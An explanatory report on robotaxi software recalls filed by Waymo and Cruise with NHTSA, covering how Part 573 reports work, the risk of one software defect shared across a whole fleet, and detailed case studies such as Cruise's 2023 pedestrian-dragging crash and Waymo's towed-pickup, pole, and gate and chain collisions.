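# Robotaxi software recalls and the risk of one defect in every vehicle

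## What a software recall is and what common-mode failure means

The recall reports that the robotaxi company Waymo files with the US government include an "estimated percentage with defect". Waymo entered 100% for 444 vehicles in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) and for 3,871 vehicles in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. The hardware and software that drive it make up its automated driving system (ADS). In a recall, a manufacturer formally declares that its product has a safety defect and provides a free remedy. The remedy in a robotaxi recall is usually a software update, and the cars may keep carrying passengers throughout. Waymo (owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company), Cruise (which belonged to General Motors) and Zoox (owned by Amazon) have all run robotaxis in American cities. All three have recalled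 their driving software since 2022 and filed the recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

The percentage is the share of recalled units "estimated to actually contain the defect", according to the regulation behind these reports, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). If a supplier ships a bad batch of bolts and a carmaker cannot tell which cars got them, the carmaker might recall 50,000 cars and estimate that 2% have a bad bolt. With a software defect, the carmaker can tell which cars are affected, because every car on the same release, meaning the same dated version of the driving software, has the same code and so the same flaw.

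The 100% in these recall reports is the estimated share of recalled vehicles that have the defect, not how often they fail. Fox Business's *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* says regulators estimated a "100% defect rate" for 3,791 Waymo vehicles, but the estimate was Waymo's own. The chronology in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains one incident, in which an empty car slowed for floodwater and then drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), for a recall over school buses, gives the same 100% for 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. These counts are minimums, because a company can list only the misbehaviour it notices. Dividing them by the size of the fleet doesn't tell you much, because a car with no incident may never have met the situation that triggers the defect.

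### How the software drives

An ADS repeats the same cycle many times a second. Perception software uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to work out what is around the car, such as a cyclist, a kerb or a red light. Prediction software estimates where each moving thing will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then computes a path and a speed that make progress, follow the traffic rules and avoid places where others are likely to be. In many current systems one neural network does work that separate programs used to do, so these names describe functions more than separate programs. The system also uses maps, and a recall can cover them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) concerns 672 units with software older than the release of 29 May 2024 and a map older than the update of 4 June.

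Waymo's recalls include flaws in each of these functions. In the 2024 case, the software mispredicted the motion of a pickup truck being towed. In the flood case, perception worked at least in part, since the car had detected the water, but the decision to slow down and keep going was wrong. Waymo says cars drove into freeway construction zones because the ADS either failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

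The functions also depend on one another. Waymo traced its school bus recall to a release that changed how the ADS predicts the intentions of other road users. After the change, the software sometimes computed that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car moved off while the bus's stop arm was still out. The feature that keeps Waymo's cars from obstructing buses was older than that release and, according to Waymo, had not produced this behaviour before.

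A company has practical reasons to keep its whole fleet on one release. The evidence that a release is safe, which comes from simulation, test tracks and road miles, is specific to that release, so each additional version on the road would need its own evidence. Engineers can also compare incidents from different cities without sorting them by software version. An update can spread a correction through the fleet as easily as a flaw. Waymo installed its school bus fix on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. Its reports routinely state that production vehicles "receive the latest software release".

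In practice, a fleet runs one software release or a few at a time. Waymo rolled out its November 2025 fix in steps, so for twelve days some vehicles ran the old software while others ran the new. The release it corrected was dated 20 August but was not widely deployed until mid-September. Waymo also runs two generations of its ADS, the fifth and the sixth. Both can have the same flaw, as in the flood recall, though the construction-zone recall covered only the fifth.

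### From defect to recall

Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer must notify the government once it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith that the defect is related to motor vehicle safety". NHTSA (2016) explained in an enforcement bulletin how the law applies to automated driving. The agency treats software, including updates, as motor vehicle equipment. It requires more than a trivial number of failures to establish a software defect when the root cause is unknown, but none when engineers know the cause.

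Whether a defect is related to safety depends on the harm it could cause in the future, so a clean record so far does not rule out a safety defect. NHTSA also cites a court ruling that treats a defect as an unreasonable risk on its face if it is systematic and prevalent in a class of vehicles. A flaw in software that every car runs would seem to fit that description.

After its decision, the manufacturer has five working days to send NHTSA a Part 573 report, named for the part of the federal regulations that requires it. The first version must identify the manufacturer and the affected units and describe the defect. The manufacturer can add the other required details once it has confirmed them: the number of units, the percentage with the defect, the safety risk, a chronology of the events that led to the decision, and the remedy.

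NHTSA also requires manufacturers to explain how the recalled units differ from similar units left out of the recall. The difference might be a batch number for a bolt, but for Waymo it is often a software release date. Even the "production dates" in a recall report can be software dates. In the school bus report, they run from the flawed release on 20 August 2025 to the corrected one on 5 November. The E in a recall number such as 24E-013 means that the recall covers equipment, which in Waymo's case is the ADS rather than the whole car.

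The next steps in an ordinary recall are slow. Under the U.S. Code, the manufacturer must notify the registered owners, and NHTSA (2011) requires the envelope to carry the words "SAFETY", "RECALL" and "NOTICE" in capitals. The manufacturer can repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price, less an allowance, but the U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* bars it from charging for the remedy. It then has to wait for owners to bring their cars in, and some never do.

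Waymo owns every affected car, so it has nobody to send recall letters to. Its recent reports list "No Owners" and "No Dealers" where the dates for those letters would go. *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA's letter acknowledging the flood recall, still includes the reminder to submit a draft owner notification.

A company that owns and updates its fleet can also fix a flaw in every car before deciding on a recall. This is possible because the five working days run from the company's decision that a defect is safety-related, not from the first incident or the repair. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), dated 12 May, covers 1,212 units with software older than the release of 7 November 2024, which came six months before the report.

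In the flood recall, by contrast, Waymo issued the recall before it had a final software fix. On 20 April 2026, the day of the incident, it restricted when and where its cars could drive. This counts as an interim remedy, a temporary measure that a company uses until it has corrected the software. Waymo decided on a recall on 24 April, and NHTSA dates the company's report 1 May, five working days later. NHTSA then demanded an amended report because the first did not include a final remedy.

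The Straits Times, in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, reported that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026. One concerned manual traffic control, such as a police officer directing cars at a junction, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. Each recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

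A company can recall software that none of its cars still run. In February 2024, Waymo recalled the software that two of its cars were running when they struck the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the company wrote that a recall typically tells an owner about a required repair, whereas this one told the public about an update it had begun installing in December 2023. Waymo said it chose to file after reviewing the collisions and consulting with NHTSA. In its formal report, it states that its Safety Board found a filing warranted "to fulfill relevant notification obligations".

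The two accounts of the recall, "voluntary" and "obligations", are compatible up to a point. Waymo volunteered in the sense that NHTSA had not ordered the recall, but a manufacturer must report a defect once it has decided that the defect is safety-related. The regulation applies to vehicles and equipment that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", and it is debatable whether a taxi that Waymo owns, maps and updates has ever done so, but Waymo files reports anyway.

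### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure occurs when several units fail in the same way because they share a design, a component or software. Engineers worried about such failures long before robotaxis existed. For example, a power plant may have a cooling pump and an identical spare. The spare helps if one pump breaks down on its own, but not if both stop because they have the same badly designed seal.

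In a common-cause failure, one event or condition brings down several units, which may be of different kinds and may fail in different ways, as when floodwater shorts out a control panel and stalls a diesel generator. Some engineers treat common-mode failure as a special case of common-cause failure, and others use the terms interchangeably, but the distinction is useful for robotaxis. If a mobile network outage stops the cars of two rival companies, the failures have a common cause, even if the companies share no code. An example of common-mode failure is fifty cars on one software release misreading the same kind of sign, even if the mistakes happen in different months.

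The worry is less about losing a backup than about how many cars go wrong and how close together, because cars in a fleet are not spares for one another in the way that pumps are. Knowing that every car has the same defect is not enough to determine either, and people often conflate several different claims when they use the phrase "the same defect in every car."

A shared defect is a flaw present in every vehicle because all of them run the same software. It exists even when the whole fleet is parked. A trigger is a road situation, such as a flooded lane, in which the defect causes wrong behaviour. A trigger that lies in the path of several cars is a shared trigger. The towed pickup in Phoenix was one, and the two cars hit it several minutes apart. In a simultaneous failure, many vehicles fail at about the same time, which requires them to meet the same trigger together.

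Suppose a fleet of 100 identical cars runs software that cannot interpret a portable traffic light, the kind road crews tow in on a trailer, so any car that reaches one stops and stays there. Each day, a different car meets such a light. Each failure blocks a lane, annoys some drivers, and requires a call to remote assistance, the staff who answer a driverless car's questions from a distance. If the company takes ten days to spot the pattern and correct the software on every car, only ten cars fail. If it never spots the pattern, all 100 fail, one a day over 100 days.

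Now suppose that a marathon closes the centre of the city, crews put portable lights on every diversion, and all 100 cars reach one of these lights within the same hour and stop. A correction that takes ten days comes too late for all of them. A remote assistance desk staffed for one such call a day gets 100, and the cars block each other, buses and ambulances. The software and the kind of light are the same as before, and a Part 573 report would list the percentage of cars with the defect as 100% in both cases.

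Most real triggers fall between those extremes. School buses stop all over a city on ordinary weekdays, and the 12 citations in Waymo's school bus recall came over about seven weeks. Construction zones can cause failures much closer together. Waymo lists seven cars that entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026 alone.

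## Cruise's recalls over a bus collision and a pull-over after a crash

Cruise recalled its driving software four times between 2022 and 2024. Three of the recalls each followed a single crash. For all four, Cruise estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. Each recall covered more cars than the one before because the fleet was growing.

| Recall | Defect | Flawed software in use | Vehicles | Collisions Cruise linked to it |
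|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22E-072 | Hard stop during a left turn | May to July 2022 | 80 | 1 |
| 23E-029 | Wrong prediction for an articulated bus | January to March 2023 | 300 | 1 |
| 23E-086 | Pull-over after hitting a pedestrian | October 2021 to October 2023 | 950 | 1 |
| 24E-067 | Unexpected hard braking | June 2021 to May 2024 | 1,194 | Up to 8 |

### A bus that bends in the middle

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. Cruise put the speed at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. The bus was articulated, with a flexible joint between its front and rear sections that let it bend as it turned.

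According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) on the bus collision, the bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the car, and the ADS detected both its front and rear sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section completely blocked the car's view of the front section. The software kept predicting the hidden front section's motion, expecting it to continue forward with traffic and the rear section to move forward with it. When the bus slowed, the software still predicted that the rear section, now directly ahead of the car, would keep moving away, so the ADS began braking too late.

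Both assumptions behind that prediction are reasonable. A car whose software dropped every object that passed out of view would be dangerous around parked vans, and the front of an articulated vehicle is normally a good guide to where the back will go. But the software gave more weight to its guess about the hidden front section than to its measurement of the visible rear. Cruise doesn't explain why, though it lists the conditions for the error: the ADS had to see both sections at first, the rear had to hide the front completely, and the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds.

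Those conditions are narrow enough that the fleet ran the software for ten weeks before the first collision. Cruise introduced the flaw in a release dated 12 January 2023 and carried it into another dated 9 February. It looks like a regression, a fault that an update introduces into behaviour that worked before, although Cruise doesn't say how its older software handled articulated vehicles. The problem also extended to tractor-trailers, which NHTSA named in its letter acknowledging the recall.

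Cruise installed corrected software on every affected car on 25 March, two days after the collision, and the taxi service continued. It decided to file a recall on 29 March and submitted the report on 3 April, when no car had the flaw any more. Cruise updated the cars very quickly, but according to its chronology, it was still evaluating the update after the whole fleet had received it.

### The pull-over of 2 October 2023

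Cruise (2024) filed two outside reviews of its most serious crash with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, looked for the technical cause. The public version of Exponent's analysis has many redactions.

On the evening of the crash, a woman crossed a street in downtown San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one when a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car, which had no passengers, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Within a tenth of a second it began to move again, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

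Cruise had designed its cars to move after some collisions, because a car standing in traffic is a hazard too. The software chose either an emergency stop, in which the car stays where it is, or an "outermost lane stop", in which it pulls over. It chose based on what the car had hit, on which side, and how badly it had probably hurt someone. In this crash, the impact was frontal and should have led to an emergency stop. The software classified it as a side impact, which it rated as less severe, and the car pulled over.

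The software misjudged which side of the car had been hit because it relied on where the car's tracking data had placed the object just before contact, a method that worked badly for a person lying in the road. She was so close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect almost nothing of her except one raised leg, which stuck out towards the neighbouring lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car rather than in front of it.

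A map error made things worse. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for pulling over. But the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on to find another.

The car drove on after the October crash because its software had no reliable position for the pedestrian, who had dropped out of the lidar's view. The software did lose track of her as a pedestrian, last classifying her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. But Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the pull-over, because the collision software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. The March bus collision also involved a position error, because the software had extrapolated the motion of a hidden section of the bus for too long.

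As the car dragged the woman, her body resisted its motion, and the wheels began to turn by different amounts. The mismatch triggered a degraded mode that Cruise had designed for malfunctions, and the car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent analysis by a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. One of the car's side cameras had her legs in view throughout.

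Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The design was inadequate for the situation, so any of the other recalled cars would presumably have done the same with the same map and sensor readings.

Koopman objects most to how quickly the car moved again. It set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote assistance staff in Arizona could have looked at the scene, and he argues that it should have needed their approval to move. Exponent partly agrees, writing that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

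Koopman and Exponent disagree more about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting the woman if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, around the time she landed in its lane. The ADS sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent emphasises that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that companies promote these cars as having superhuman reaction times, and that this one didn't react especially quickly. He also criticises the car's acceleration from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still walking across its lane. It sped up because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived.

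The recall covers only the collision-detection software, not this earlier behaviour. Cruise said that with the update its car would have stayed still after the impact, a much narrower claim than saying it would have avoided hitting her. NHTSA was already investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

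### How often it could happen again

Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out when the error could recur. On 26 October, it concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. The estimate appears in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) for the October crash, a document attached to NHTSA's standard form. The form itself, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), omits the estimate because its chronology ends on 23 October.

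The range is wide and Cruise gives no breakdown of it, but a rough check is possible. According to Quinn Emanuel, the crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars. If such collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in *m* miles is 1 − e^(−*m*/*M*), where *M* is the average number of miles between them. Over five million miles, the chance is about 39% if *M* is 10 million and about 5% if it is 100 million.

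So the crash fits the pessimistic end of the range better, but it's weak evidence because Cruise looked for this defect only after it had hurt someone. A fleet could have dozens of undiscovered flaws, each this rare, and the first to appear would look like bad luck. The recall report dates the affected software back to October 2021, so the flaw may have been on the road for almost two years before anyone noticed it. Cruise also gave the interval in miles, which a larger fleet covers sooner.

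### A left turn and hard braking

Cruise's first recall concerned a crash on 3 June 2022. One of its cars was making an unprotected left turn (across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). An oncoming car was going about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other car instead went straight and hit it near the right rear corner.

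In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise defended braking as the less dangerous option at the time. It said its cars had made more than 123,560 driverless turns of this kind with only one such incident, and that the police had put most of the blame on the other driver. Cruise filed the recall because NHTSA suggested it as the way to inform the public. But it also said its updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

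Before releasing the new software, Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across the fleet and shrank the area where the cars could drive. It brought the turns back gradually after the update of 6 July.

The hard-braking recall took much longer. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three reports of rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard as another road user came up fast behind it. All three cars had a safety driver on board. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists several possible causes: the software could wrongly predict the path of a road user close behind, the sensors could lose precision at very short range, or the car could react to a supposed danger ahead.

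Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. It had given the agency data in which its cars braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers, and it filed the recall in August 2024 to close the investigation. By then the company had identified eight collisions that might be related. Cruise had no single faulty release to replace. It had made a series of updates to perception, prediction and planning, which it said had "significantly reduced the risk", though it did not claim to have removed it.

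### Why the October crash grounded the fleet

Cruise removed the bus defect from its fleet in two days. After the October crash, its driverless cars stayed on the road for more than three weeks, and its chronology lists no temporary restriction like the 2022 ban on left turns. Cruise could have imposed a crude restriction by making cars stay where they were after any contact with something other than a vehicle, even if that blocked a lane. By 2 November, corrected software was running on the supervised test fleet, so the difficulty of the repair doesn't explain why the driverless service stayed shut.

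The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city, citing its new risk estimate, the DMV's decision and a wish to improve trust.

The DMV gave two grounds, one about the software and one about Cruise's conduct. The car in the crash was operating under the company's commercial permit, but the DMV was concerned that cars on Cruise's testing permit might "also lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner". It was treating one car's behaviour as evidence of a defect that the others might share. The second ground was that Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over when it met the DMV on 3 October.

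Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and wait for questions. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings, including those with NHTSA and the DMV, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. In a fourth meeting, with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, the video played properly and the officials immediately asked about the car's second movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency.

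Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports, although NHTSA requires them to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) states that the agency had the video on 3 October, but Cruise omitted the dragging from its reports of 3 and 11 October and first described it in an updated report on 3 November. Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million and to send NHTSA regular reports on its software updates and its cars' traffic violations.

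Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and bad judgement. But the firm had not interviewed the regulators, and Smith (2024) points out that its clients included Cruise and General Motors. Cruise later admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It accepted a $500,000 criminal fine in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors put a charge on hold while the company meets certain conditions.

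It's hard to know whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been more open from the start. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and the timing gives that view some support, since in mid-October the DMV was still talking to Cruise about expanding the fleet. But Cruise didn't upload the full video to the DMV until 13 October, eleven days before the suspension, and the DMV would have been concerned about the software anyway.

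Much of Cruise's senior leadership left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce in December 2023. It resumed driving in May 2024 with human supervisors behind the wheel, but never reopened its driverless taxi service. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition, and moved the work into driver assistance for privately owned cars. Cruise's driverless cars had run with the bus correction for seven months when the fleet stopped, and Cruise reported no repeat of that collision. Because the driverless service never reopened, the pull-over correction was never used in it.

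## Waymo's recalls over a towed truck, a telephone pole, and gates and chains

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix when a driverless Waymo car hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo described the two collisions as "several minutes" apart in its recall report, but the times in its crash reports are two minutes apart, 10:25 Pacific time in *Report 30270-7013* (2024) and 10:27 in *Report 30270-6878* (2023). Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

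The tow truck was driving straight in a centre lane meant for turning traffic. It was pulling the pickup at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where the Waymo cars were. According to Waymo, the pickup's rearmost axle had a large steering angle. The pickup was facing backwards, so this was presumably its front axle, with the wheels turned to one side. Turned wheels keep pushing a vehicle sideways, so the pickup never lined up behind the tow truck as a trailer would.

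Waymo said its software wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, but it didn't say what the software predicted instead. The software may have treated the pickup like a trailer partway through a turn, which sits at an angle briefly before straightening out. It would then have predicted that the lane would be clear by the time the car drew level. Perception seems to have worked, since the software was predicting the towed pickup's motion. Cruise's software had made a related mistake nine months earlier, when it misjudged the rear half of an articulated bus.

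### Why the second car did the same thing

Both Waymo cars were in the left-hand travel lane, and both hit the pickup with their front left side. The first car was heading south at 35 mph and the second east at 23 mph, so the tow truck must have changed direction in between. The error happened again despite these differences, which is good evidence for a single flaw. The second car had the same software, met the same odd arrangement of vehicles and, as far as anyone can tell from outside, computed the same wrong forecast.

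The first collision did not prevent the second. Waymo's chronology mentions no warning to other cars, and staff had only two minutes to understand the collision, realise that the tow truck hadn't stopped and find the cars in its path. A human driver arriving two minutes later would have known just as little about the first collision, but human drivers differ, and the next one might have hung back from such a strange sight. It would take some coincidence for two unrelated drivers to make the same mistake in a row. Two cars running the same program would be expected to repeat a mistake if the second met the same situation as the first.

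Not every Waymo car would necessarily have hit the pickup. One in the right-hand lane might have passed without trouble, though Waymo doesn't say whether any did.

Both collisions involved the same badly towed pickup, so they count as little more than one event when estimating how often such a trigger appears. Waymo called the towing arrangement "exceptionally rare" in its recall report, which seems fair given that the company had driven more than 10 million driverless miles by February 2024. Once a rare trigger appears, the number of cars that encounter it depends on how many the company has nearby.

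Waymo prepared an expedited update and began installing it on 20 December, nine days after the collisions. The last of the 444 affected vehicles received it on 12 January 2024. The taxi service kept running throughout, and the chronology lists no interim remedy, so some cars drove with the flaw for up to a month after it caused the two collisions. Waymo was relying on the trigger being rare, and the flaw caused no more collisions before the update was complete.

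The recall that followed was Waymo's first, according to Newsday. Waymo told NHTSA about the collisions on 15 December and discussed them with the agency four more times before deciding to file on 7 February. It maintained that the risk had been low and said it filed because of the collisions' "unique characteristics". It also called the damage minor, although it reported that a vehicle had to be towed away after the second collision. NHTSA described the defect more broadly, writing that the software may inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle, without mentioning the unusual angle.

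The update may not have dealt with towed loads in general. On 13 May 2024, four months after the last car received it, somebody recorded a Waymo car in Phoenix repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists the incident. In a second letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), the agency asked Waymo how its system accounts for things that normally stand still but appear to be moving, such as objects on a trailer. The tree could well have exposed a different flaw, because a tree moving down the road is harder to classify than a pickup at an angle, which is still recognisably a vehicle.

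### The pole in the alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car drove into a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The person waiting for the car heard the crash but didn't see it, according to The Drive.

Waymo gave a more exact account of this defect than of the towed-truck one. A car could hit a pole only if four conditions held together:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the surface the car could drive on.
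2. The perception software had given the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm the car would do or suffer by hitting an object. A driving system needs some such estimate, because a car that treated a drifting plastic bag like a concrete block would brake hard for it and risk being hit by other drivers. But if a solid object's score is too low, the car may hit it. Waymo hasn't explained why its software gave a wooden pole a low score.

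A hard road edge in the map marks a boundary, such as a kerb, that the car should not cross. On an ordinary street, a kerb usually separates the poles from the traffic, and the map records it. The map had no such edge in this alley. Waymo said part of the remedy was to ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, so the map had apparently not met the company's own standard.

The crash involved two faults, one in perception and one in the map. Because all four conditions had to hold, correcting either fault would have kept the car off the pole. The fourth condition was that no other object stood beside the pole. If somebody had left a bin there, the car might have avoided both, and Waymo would have learned nothing about either fault. Similar clutter may have hidden the problem for some time.

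Unlike the tow truck, the pole stays in one place, so any Waymo car pulling over there could have repeated the collision until Waymo corrected the software or the map. But a fixed hazard is easy to correct for once the company knows about it, and Waymo began producing map corrections on the day of the crash.

Waymo then installed new software on all 672 affected vehicles between 29 May and 3 June, and all of them were using the corrected map by 6 June, sixteen days after the only collision in the report's chronology. Those vehicles were the entire fleet, according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*. This was quick, given that engineers installed the update in person at Waymo's depot, as The Drive reported. None of Waymo's later recalls concerns poles.

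A Waymo spokesperson told The Robot Report that the company had "chosen to file a voluntary software recall" over the telephone pole crash. Waymo's formal report describes a single crash that an internal committee handled, and does not mention that NHTSA had opened an investigation into the same driving system eight days earlier. Two days after the crash, the agency added it to the investigation's list of incidents, with a link to a YouTube video.

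### Gates, chains and a federal investigation

NHTSA opened the investigation on 13 May 2024 with its *ODI Resume* (2024), which covers 22 incidents, including 17 crashes. Waymo cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, driven in opposing lanes, or entered construction zones. Fortune (2024) reported that the agency had opened at least four investigations of fully or partly automated vehicles within a month and seemed to be getting more aggressive.

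By 23 May the list had grown to 31 incidents. Eleven of them came from posts and videos on sites such as Reddit and YouTube. A standing federal order requires Waymo to report crashes, but when a car drives on the wrong side of the road and hits nothing, NHTSA may find out only because a bystander filmed it.

NHTSA was concerned that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Seven of the incidents on the list were collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo later told NHTSA about nine more, the last of them on 11 December 2024. The 16 collisions happened over two years and injured no one.

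The true number is probably higher. Waymo's *Report 30270-6854* describes an automatic gate that closed on a passing car at an apartment complex in Tempe in November 2023. That report isn't on NHTSA's list, and the collision happened before all nine that Waymo added, so it seems to be missing from both counts.

Waymo attributed the collisions either to how its software detected a barrier or to what the software did next. This broad explanation covers both perception and planning, and the individual crash reports suggest at least three different problems.

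Some of the cars drove into chains at walking pace. In Waymo's *Report 30270-5318* (2023), a car leaving a San Francisco parking lot at 2 mph caught a chain that ran from a road sign to a temporary pole, and the tension pulled the sign down. Waymo's *Report 30270-7729* (2024) describes a car in Santa Monica that turned into a chain hanging across part of a parking lot. Waymo doesn't explain either crash, but the likeliest explanation is that the cars failed to detect the chains, because a chain is thin and mostly surrounded by air.

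A gate is much bigger than a chain, but to get past a closing one, or to decide to wait, the car has to predict where the gate will be in a second or two. In Waymo's *Report 30270-6561* (2023), a closing gate struck the side sensors and mirror of a car leaving a Phoenix high school at 19 mph. In Waymo's *Report 30270-7308* (2024), a gate in Los Angeles had also started to close when a car reached it at 8 mph.

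In December 2024, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped correctly at a closed gate arm (Waymo, *Report 30270-9561*, 2025). When the arm rose to let another vehicle through, the Waymo car tried to follow, and the arm came down on the front of the Waymo car. The car had evidently detected the arm, because it had stopped for it, but its software did not account for the fact that such arms often let through one vehicle at a time.

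So the gate recall looks like it covered several flaws with similar results. The remedy also suggests this, since Waymo made a series of software improvements "culminating in" the release of 7 November 2024 and didn't describe any single correction. Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank in all three recalls, so an outsider can't tell for certain whether there was one flaw or several.

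NHTSA also viewed the problem more broadly than Waymo's recall, which covers only collisions. In its second letter, NHTSA counted gates and chains as traffic control devices when their purpose is to control traffic on private property. On that view, a chain across an entrance is both an obstacle and a notice that the entrance is closed. A car that drove around the chain would avoid a collision but would still be somewhere it shouldn't be. The agency asked how Waymo keeps its cars out of gated properties and how it handles devices that someone moves after the company has mapped an area.

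### Four and a half months between the fix and the recall

The November release reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024. On 1 May 2025 Waymo decided to recall 1,212 vehicles, and it reported the recall on 12 May, four and a half months after the last of them had received the update. The company said that the recall affected neither its operations nor any vehicle then in use, Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo updates 1,200+ robotaxis in software recall*.

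Waymo says its safety staff had already identified chains and gates as "an area for improvement" and that updates were in progress before NHTSA began asking about them. It says it discussed "comparative risk for autonomous vehicles" with the agency over the following months. Waymo doesn't explain its argument, but the phrase suggests a comparison with human drivers, who also have many low-speed collisions.

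That comparison and NHTSA's remark about competent drivers lead to different answers, because a fleet can crash less often than people do overall and still hit a chain that nearly any attentive person would have noticed. NHTSA's test seems better for deciding on a recall, because a recall addresses a particular flaw, which a good record elsewhere doesn't correct. Waymo's comparison is more useful for deciding whether the cars should be on the road until the flaw is fixed.

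In all three recall reports, the affected systems date back to 17 March 2022. The flaws may therefore have been gaps in the driving system from early on, unlike Cruise's bus defect, which came in with a particular release. The shared date would be weaker evidence of this if Waymo simply recalled everything older than each fix.

### Collisions after the update

Waymo said that the November release had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting chains and gates. It did not say the collisions had stopped, and they continued. In April 2025, one car hit a metal chain at a parking lot entrance in Tempe (Waymo, *Report 30270-10631*, 2025), and another hit a chain in Phoenix (Waymo, *Report 30270-11297*, 2025). The next month, a car in Tempe hit a hanging chain while turning, in almost the same way as the Santa Monica car a year earlier (Waymo, *Report 30270-10891*, 2025).

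The gate-arm mistake also happened again. Waymo's *Report 30270-10561* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that waited behind another vehicle at a closed gate arm, then tried to follow it through and had the arm come down on its front. This was also in April 2025, four months after the Los Angeles case. As with the tow truck, two copies of the software made the same error, but further apart in time and at two similar gates.

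That makes at least four collisions in two months, against 16 in the two years that the recall report covers. The fleet was much bigger by then (Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 and 1,212 in May 2025), so some increase in the raw count is expected. Even so, it's hard to see a large reduction in these numbers. But four is a small count, other months may have been better, and a fair comparison would need the number of times that cars met a gate or chain, which Waymo hasn't published. The speeds were very low, between 2 and 5 mph.

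Waymo learned of the damage to the Phoenix chain on 26 June, more than two months after its car hit the chain. A contact that gentle can evidently go unnoticed, and crash reports may be missing others like it.

All four collisions fall outside the recall, which applies only to software older than the November release. NHTSA had the reports on at least three of them by the end of June. On 25 July 2025, NHTSA closed its 14-month investigation without further action, citing the pole and gate recalls and its own analysis of the data (Reuters, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025).

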